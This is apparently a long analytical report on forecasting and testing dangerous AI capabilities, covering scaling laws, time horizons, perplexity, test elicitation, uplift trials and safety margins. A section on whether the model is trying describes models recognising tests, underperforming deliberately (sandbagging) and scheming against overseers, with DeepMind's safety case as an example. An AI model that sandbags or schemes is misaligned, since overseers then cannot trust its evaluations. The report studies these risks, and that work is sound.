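Developers might still get a warning during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a model will form "induction heads", simple internal mechanisms that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. It bases each forecast on a precursor inside the model and gives a range for the timing. A developer who had such a precursor for a dangerous ability could pause training before the ability appeared. But to find the precursor, researchers need to know which mechanism they are looking for, and they understand induction heads far better than whatever would let a model plan a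 cyberattack.

### Predicting scores from smaller or earlier models

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming skill before the model finished training. It based the forecast on how models with at most one-thousandth of GPT-4's compute performed on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty.

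OpenAI published detailed results only for the third-easiest group of problems, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. According to OpenAI, very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so it needed problems that smaller models could solve at least occasionally. The hardest problems, which smaller models are least likely to solve, may be the ones that matter for a dangerous capability.

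Researchers outside the companies can rarely train their own series of models, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing ones in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight standard tests and found that three underlying numbers accounted for about 97% of the differences in scores between models. They then fitted S-shaped curves relating those numbers to performance on harder tasks for the 47 models trained with the least compute, and used the curves to predict the performance of the other 30.

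Ruan and colleagues predicted models' scores on harder tests from the same models' scores on ordinary ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the typical (root-mean-square) error was between 6 and 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 points for predictions from training compute alone. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, with good results. A developer could use this method to predict what an existing model can do, and outsiders could use it to judge a rival's model. But to use it before training, the developer would first have to forecast the model's scores on the ordinary tests.

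Other researchers have found that such forecasts often fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. They also found that one set of training data could seem to produce better models than another when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse models when they measured it on computer code.

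Some of these failures come from limited data. Scores on one reading test showed no visible trend across models with similar losses, but a clearer trend across models with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem, and several later studies have reported smaller forecasting errors.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy directly from compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points for models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit. It excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were too noisy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) extended a curve to eight times the largest fitted compute, and both the loss and the combined score on a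 set of tests matched its predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaced the fixed formula with a neural network trained on records of many earlier training runs. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, but it requires a record of the model's accuracy so far.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead developers can forecast by fitting curves to smaller and smaller models. Forecasts of the pass rate on one set of problems were reliable only if the largest model in the fit was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error was then around 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so a true rate of 10% would be forecast as roughly 8% to 13%.

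The same researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, which matters for misuse because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 11% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 69% of the time. To forecast success within 10,000 attempts, they needed a model with about a thirtieth of the target model's compute, and the errors were larger.

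*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals most directly with abilities that small models don't have. The researchers gave models varying amounts of help with each question. Even models that scored almost zero unaided improved smoothly as the help increased. The researchers fitted a curve relating scores to the amount of help and the size of the model, then set the help to zero to predict how well much larger models would do unaided. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. In one example, the largest model had 5,600 times as much compute as the models used to fit the curve.

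This is the best evidence so far that developers can forecast a capability even when their current models score zero on it, and the researchers hope that safety teams will use the method to anticipate dangerous capabilities. However, they tested it on benchmarks, where they could give a model a measured amount of help towards a known answer. Nobody can do that for an attack that no one has yet worked out how to carry out. The median error was 4.3 points, so half the forecasts were off by more than that.

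### Extending the trend in METR's time horizon

Forecasters who don't know a developer's training plans can extrapolate capabilities by date instead of by compute. The most widely used trend is in METR's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

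METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was closer to seven months. Which figure to use depends on whether the faster recent pace will last, and forecasters can't determine that from the trend alone.

If the horizon is now 16 hours, it has to double about 3.4 times to reach one working month, or 167 hours. That would take about 300 days at 89 days per doubling and about 700 days at 207. If the count starts in March 2026, when METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, the horizon would reach a working month in January 2027 at the faster pace and in February 2028 at the slower one. A company that needed a year to prepare its safeguards would have enough time only at the slower pace.

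The point from which forecasters extend the curve is also uncertain. METR estimated Mythos's time horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, and said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long enough to challenge such models. The true horizon may already have been much longer, in which case both dates are too late.

Even an exact horizon wouldn't show when a dangerous capability will appear. A model that fails half the time might be useless for an operation that has to work on the first attempt, but good enough for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts unnoticed. Performance on software tasks is also weak evidence of whether a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

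### The record of expert forecasts

Experts who considered all the available evidence have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for forecasters to predict the best AI test scores a year ahead. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they expected 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics, but the best model reached 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, but overestimated how quickly image-recognition systems would learn to withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

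Longer-range forecasts also underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction in other fields, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The Institute wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert in its newer surveys was still substantially underestimating progress.

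Not every forecast was too low. *Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews its author's earlier predictions about GPT-4, which used the relation between loss and scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. He had predicted a loss of 1.87 per word, and GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% implied a loss of about 1.85. He had to infer this loss from the score, so the comparison doesn't check loss and score independently, but it does suggest that an outsider with a simple curve could come close.

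A few well-known misses don't prove that experts will always be too cautious in their forecasts, and people remember the surprises better than the forecasts that came true. But a developer planning safeguards is worse off if a capability arrives sooner than expected than if it arrives later. A late arrival means the safeguards are ready early, while an early one leaves the developer with a model it isn't ready to control and rivals who may be about to build the same thing.

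### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers track their progress by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. Pachocki also released figures that the company had previously kept secret, and OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, alongside other tests, in shared safety standards.

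| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (assuming natural logarithms) | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Perplexity has several advantages as an indicator. Developers can forecast it from small models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It still distinguishes between models that have all mastered a test. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking for himself in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute.

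The abilities in the last column were matched to the numbers only afterwards, which is a weakness for anyone trying to locate a threshold in advance. Pachocki and Yudkowsky agree on this, though they disagree about a great deal else. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular abilities would appear at particular levels. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale.

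It's also unclear how much of the change in ability comes from lower perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that models improve in many ways at once, so a model could have lower perplexity and a new mathematical skill without one causing the other.

Pachocki himself lists four problems with the measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. And nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

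A safety limit on perplexity can miss large gains in capability from later training. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress in that period came from training models to reason at length before answering. Such a limit would have allowed nearly all of the increase in METR's time horizon, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected the method behind its recent figures, which lowered some of them by up to 20%, but the increase would still be about fiftyfold.

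The lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown, which makes it hard to say how far apart two models are. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, as much as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. If it is 0.40, the same fall would remove only a fifteenth. A safety margin of 0.02 could therefore cover only a small improvement or a whole generation of models.

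Comparison between companies looks easier to fix. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, divided into tokens the same way, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, placing the model near the one underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring error per byte of text instead, so that companies that divide text into tokens differently can compare results. They would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's text is its internal code, which rivals can't normally see, and results on it may not reveal much about a model's knowledge of biology.

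Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risk, worries that the shape of the published curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little test text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit. To justify one, he would need a reason to think that models scoring above it are safe and models scoring below it might not be.

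### From a forecast score to a forecast harm

Scaling laws work because researchers know both the compute and the loss for many models. For test scores they have fewer cases and larger errors, but they can still fit a curve to some models and check it on others. They can't do this for catastrophic harm because there are no past AI catastrophes to use as data.

If OpenAI had correctly predicted Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench, its test of diagnosing failed experiments, before training the model, it would have known that Astra would pass the indicative threshold of 36.4% and could have prepared stronger safeguards in advance. It still wouldn't have known how much Astra would help a novice, because no one has measured how a novice's chance of success changes with the score.

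Researchers could fill part of this gap by asking novices to carry out safe laboratory procedures with the help of successive models, recording how many succeed, and fitting a curve that relates the success rate to the models' test scores. Each point on the curve would require a new trial with new participants, and researchers would still have to judge what success at a safe procedure implies about a real attack. The curve would also go out of date as conditions outside the model changed.

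Forecasts are more useful for warning than for reassurance. If a developer predicts that its next model will score 60% on TroubleshootingBench, it has good reason to prepare. A prediction of 33% gives little assurance that the model will stay below the threshold, because it is only 3.4 points under it, which is less than the median error of the hinted forecasts. A developer that goes ahead on that prediction will have to test the finished model to find out whether it was right. Forecasts also don't cover abilities that no one has thought to test.

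## Whether tests can show that a model is below a threshold

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability with one good demonstration. Showing that it lacks the capability is harder, because a model that fails a test might succeed on another attempt, with better tools or with more time. Testers would have to show that the model would keep failing whatever a user was likely to try.

In the spring of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos on two simulated cyberattacks. The model couldn't finish Cooling Tower, the simulation that involves industrial control equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in an ordinary computer network.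 A newer version later finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version was probably more capable, so the first result may have been right when AISI published it, but it was soon out of date.

Arguments that a model is safe often assume that if it doesn't show a capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, examine where this assumption fails. (Both wrote as researchers at MIRI.) Getting from a failed test to "cannot cause the harm" takes four steps, and each has a condition attached:

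1. The model failed every attempt, so it can't do the task. This holds only if testers made enough attempts, gave the model the tools and time it needed, and the model was really trying.
2. Testers couldn't get the model to do the task, so nobody else will. This holds only if attackers are no better than testers at using the model, and nobody improves it or its tools afterwards.
3. The model can't do the test task, so it can't do the real one. This holds only if the real task is at least as hard.
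4. The model can't do any of the real tasks that testers considered, so it can't cause the harm. This holds only if there is no other route to it.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because testers can't list the routes they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

### How much a run of failures proves

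Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of 3%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

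That may be far more than an attacker needs. If the true rate is 0.1%, 100 trials have a 90% chance of producing no successes, yet 10,000 attempts will produce ten on average. Testers would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks, so 3,000 attempts could use 300 billion tokens. AISI usually makes about ten attempts. If all ten fail, the model's success rate could still be as high as 26% (for so few trials, the exact equation gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n).

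Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on his own computer loses little when an attempt fails, but someone growing cells may lose weeks.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble what attackers will do. If the test software keeps making the model forget what it has learned, 3,000 attempts may all fail for that one reason. More trials would then give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that software, but wouldn't show how it performs with better software.

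### Drawing out what the model can do

The software that connects a model to its task, called a harness, can greatly change the model's score. On the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that people can solve. The same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

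| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but at equal effort the harnesses still differ by 36 to 80 points. Spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

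ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, so it is the right choice for comparing them. But a tester needs the higher score to judge whether a model is below a threshold, because users will run the model with whatever software works best. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but if it did, a developer with a threshold of 80% and only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra was safely below it.

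People also mixed scores from the two harnesses when they compared models. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Anyone using the mixed figures to estimate how much one new model can add would have got 92 percentage points instead of 55.

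OpenAI couldn't understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. Its staff studied the attempts and found that the model was losing its earlier reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

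OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for that fault, because a low score on a famous test is embarrassing. But a low score on a test for a dangerous capability lets the company release its model with fewer restrictions, so it has less reason to suspect the test.

Barnett and Thiergart give an older example from cybersecurity. On one test, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of memory flaws in programs. Other researchers built better software around the same model, which let it exploit 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't say how testers drew out the ability.

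A model's score can depend on how long it is allowed to work, as well as on its tools. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the researchers used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, a higher limit added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a medical test, allowing more than 600 times the usual number of tokens added only 0.3 points.

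Models also did better when they could submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if it wasn't. Someone trying to break into a computer normally finds out whether he got in, so the larger gain may be the better guide for hacking.

These results suggest that testers can make a stronger case that a model is below a threshold by repeatedly raising the token budget and plotting the score against it. If the curve flattens well below the threshold, as it did on HealthBench, more tokens probably won't get the model past it, although different tools still might. If the curve is still rising when testing stops, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's set of short hacking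 tasks.

They also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets and solve harder tasks there. A company that tests each model with the same modest budget may therefore underestimate its newest model's capabilities by more than it underestimated the last one's. AISI knowingly accepts this when it measures trends, capping each task at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The cap is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes a low score poor evidence that a model is safe.

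Barnett and Thiergart go further and conclude that testers can't put any upper limit on a model's capability by observing only its behaviour. This seems too strong for a model that is far below a threshold. If skilled testers spend months on a model and it can't manage the easiest parts of a task, it is unlikely to have a large hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model which narrowly fails every part might still pick up what it lacks from material it reads while working. This objection is strongest for models near the threshold, whose developers may only be able to say that they can't rule the capability out.

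### What can change after the test

A developer tests one version of a model with one set of tools, and both can change. In late 2024, agents using the best outside software had an average success rate almost 40% higher on a programming test than the best model in a basic set-up, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether this is because such software has become less useful, the test has become too easy, or the software hasn't caught up with the newest models.

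More recent gains come from several sources. The newer version of Mythos finished an attack that the earlier one couldn't, without any new product launch. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of finding software flaws. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a standard allowance for later improvement, but they show that an allowance of a few percentage points would often be too small.

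Safety frameworks have tended to account only loosely for later improvements to models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% on this measure, even though the company promises to test its models with the tools an attacker might use. The reviewers wanted more detail, especially about models that improve when they get more computing power to reason with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's risks may change once someone connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users, so the developer has to assess it again. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the format of a test shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

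To rule out misuse by people, testers only have to find more of what a model can do than attackers will, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if the company publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but it's much less certain that they can outdo a government with its own specialists. A company could therefore have good grounds for saying that amateurs can't do harm with a model, but only weak grounds for saying the same about a hostile state.

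The comparison with attackers doesn't help if the worry is that an AI system will act on its own, because the system might be better at using its abilities than any tester was at finding them.

### Whether the model is trying

A tester who sees a model fail usually assumes that it did its best. That assumption is becoming less safe, because some models can distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in the two, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* goes further and says that frontier models can already make the distinction with high reliability. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

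A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. AISI's report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when testers told them to, but it found no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the possibility, because a model that held back well would look the same as one that lacked the ability.

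Underperformance can only make a score too low, so it doesn't weaken a test that shows a model has a capability. It is a serious problem for a developer whose whole argument is that its model lacks one. Google DeepMind argued from test results that its model knew too little about its own situation, and was too poor at acting unnoticed, to scheme, which means to work secretly against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) counters that the company hadn't proved that the model wasn't underperforming, and that some of its tests were narrow or overlapped. The reviewers add that in other safety-critical industries, watching how a system behaves isn't enough alone to justify a decision with such high stakes.

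### From a test to a novice in a laboratory

The biological threshold in most frameworks concerns what untrained people could achieve with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, without written procedures, and could try each task as often as they liked. The models' safety filters were switched off.

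Of the participants with models, 5.2% (four people) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those without. A difference of one person is too small to be meaningful. The model users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the gap fell just short of statistical significance. They also generally got further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

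Few people finished the tasks, so after the planned analysis Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five. They estimated that a model made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models of that period might therefore have made novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely to succeed.

The trial does not prove that the models didn't help. The researchers designed it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required more than 300 people in each group instead of about 76.

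The trial does make an effect much larger than 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely, at least for mid-2025 models used by people similar to the participants. That counts against the claim that the high test scores of the time proved novices could now do expert work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* illustrates the gap between writing a plan and carrying it out. When non-experts used models to write a plan for recovering a virus, their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of people with only the internet. In the trial, where participants had to do the work themselves, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

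The upper limit of 2.6 doesn't apply to 2026 models. Participants mostly used models such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released several newer generations of models. Trials like this take so long that their results will nearly always describe models that developers have already replaced.

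Real attackers might also get more out of the same models. The participants had four hours of training in using them and couldn't study outside the sessions, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. On the other hand, a real novice would have to find a working laboratory and materials, which the researchers provided, and join the tasks into one continuous project, which the participants didn't have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

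### Partial success as a warning

A model can often complete part of a task before it can complete the whole, so testers can treat partial success as a warning. AISI's other simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's report had concluded that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. The early version of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts.

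A model that averages 16 steps out of 32 can be much more than halfway to finishing. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, such a model would succeed at about 95% of the individual steps and finish about one attempt in five. To average 22 steps, it would need to succeed at between 97% and 98% of them, and it would finish nearly half its attempts. The real steps aren't equally hard, and Mythos finished fewer attempts than this calculation predicts. Still, a developer who saw a model reach step 16 and assumed it was halfway would have had about two months before another model finished.

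The newer version of Mythos finished six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

Partial scores gave a useful warning about the exercise here, but not about real attacks. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos could attack a well-defended system. It also says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

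### How large a safety margin has to be

A test can miss part of what a model can do, so a developer has to act before the test shows a dangerous level. The safety margin has to cover how far the test understates the model's current abilities, how much the model could improve before the next test, and how much more it could improve while the developer prepares its safeguards.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. As a rough example, a developer might test its models every six months, need three months to prepare safeguards, and believe that hacking becomes dangerous when a model can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours. It would then have to act at a task length low enough that models can't get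 from there to 40 hours within nine months.

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in nine months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| Level at which to act | 18 hours | 11 hours |
| Level if the test also misses half of the true length | 9 hours | 5 hours |

If the developer had set its trigger at 18 hours using the November estimate, and progress had then followed the February estimate, models would have gone from 18 hours to 40 in just over five months. A model could have been just under the trigger at one test and past the danger level before the next. Barnett and Thiergart describe this kind of failure, in which the gap between the warning sign and the danger is smaller than the developer expected. Testing more often and preparing the safeguards in advance would both reduce the margin the developer needs.

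More frequent tests wouldn't help with another failure they describe, in which the warning sign and the dangerous capability appear together. A new training method might improve a model at both the easier task that testers watch and the harder one they fear. The developer would then get no warning, however carefully it had calculated its margin.

Some developers build a safety margin into their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks have tiers of thresholds that trigger action well before risk becomes intolerable. Google, for example, sets an early-warning level below its critical level. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the early-warning level for cyberattacks. The company said a later revision might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues, who study AI thresholds at the University of California, Berkeley,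 welcome the disclosure but object that Google alone decided where the critical level was and how to tell whether a model had crossed it. They recommend thresholds with enough margin to allow for uncertainty.

Developers can measure how fast models improve and estimate how much their tests miss, so they can work out roughly how wide the margin should be. But the 40 hours in the example is invented, and a real developer would have to guess the number.

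## How far to go when the threshold is unknown

A developer that can only guess at which capability level the danger begins still has to decide whether to train its next model. It can decide more carefully by assigning a probability to each level where the danger might begin. In the simplest case, the developer has no rivals, so nobody else continues if it stops.

### The hazard of the next step

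Let F(x) be the probability that the actual threshold lies at or below capability x. F is close to zero for capabilities that look harmless and rises as capability grows. It needn't ever reach 1, because there may be no threshold. If the developer has reached level a without a catastrophe and is considering level b, the probability that this step crosses the threshold is called the hazard:

(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

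The numerator is the developer's initial probability that the threshold lies between a and b. The denominator is its initial probability that the threshold lies above a. Dividing by the denominator accounts for the developer having survived so far, which rules out every threshold up to a. If F is 20% at a and 30% at b, the hazard is 10/80, or 12.5%.

Suppose only one person climbs the dark ladder that illustrated Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. One of its ten rungs will kill him, and each is equally likely to be the one. The hazard of the first rung is 10%. If he survives, nine rungs are left, so the hazard of the next is one in nine, or 11%. The ladder hasn't changed, but the hazard keeps rising because each rung he survives leaves fewer that could be the fatal one. It reaches 20% on the sixth rung, 50% on the ninth and 100% on the tenth.

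Suppose his money grows fivefold on every safe rung, and he counts disaster only as losing the money. A step with hazard h multiplies his money by 5(1 − h) on average, so he considers it worth taking whenever h is below 80%. He therefore accepts the 50% hazard on the ninth rung and refuses only the tenth. Before he starts climbing, this plan has a 90% chance of ending in disaster. It still gives him the highest average return, about 195,000 times his stake, because it has a 10% chance of multiplying that stake almost two million times.

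Now suppose each rung is worth the same to him, and disaster would be 100 times as bad for him as a rung is good. On the first rung he has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 9.1, so he refuses it. The later rungs can't make up for this, since all ten together are worth only 10. He would step up only if the hazard were below one in 101, or about 1%.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that each rung is worth the same. If the money kept growing fivefold and he valued every extra pound equally, while the loss from disaster stayed at 100 times the first rung's gain, the money would soon exceed the loss and he would climb after all.

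### How much the guess decides

The climber also assumed that each rung was equally likely to be fatal. The table compares this with two other beliefs that give the same 10% risk on the first rung. In one, every rung carries a 10% risk, however many he has already climbed. In the other, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the whole ladder is harmless and a 50% chance that every rung carries a 20% risk.

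| | One rung in ten is fatal | 10% risk on every rung | Harmless, or 20% on every rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of rung 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hazard of rung 5 | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| Hazard of rung 9 | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| Hazard of rung 10 | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Rungs climbed if only money counts | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of disaster | 90% | 65% | 45% |

After the same eight safe rungs, a climber with the first belief should be much more worried than when he started, and one with the third belief should be much less worried. A developer's record of safe models therefore doesn't show by itself that the next one is safer. The danger could be remote, or the developer could have used up most of the safe levels.

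The climber who puts the loss at 100 refuses the first rung under all three beliefs, so he doesn't need to know which is right. If the hazards are smaller, he does need to know. Suppose the first rung carries a risk of only 0.5% because exactly one of 200 rungs is fatal. He then climbs 99 rungs before the hazard reaches his limit, by which point he has faced about a 50% chance of dying. If instead every rung carries a 0.5% risk, however far he has climbed, he never finds a reason to stop. A developer that checks only whether the next step is acceptable can accumulate a very large total risk this way.

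### What a safe step teaches

If the threshold is a fixed level and crossing it does immediate harm, a safe step shows that the threshold lies higher, but not how much higher.

Taking smaller steps doesn't by itself reduce the risk. A climber who leaps from the third rung to the sixth has a 3/7, or 43%, chance of disaster. If he takes the three rungs one at a time, his chance of getting through is 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5, which is 4/7, so the risk is again 43%. Small steps reduce the risk only if he can learn something from them besides the fact that he survived, and would stop because of it.

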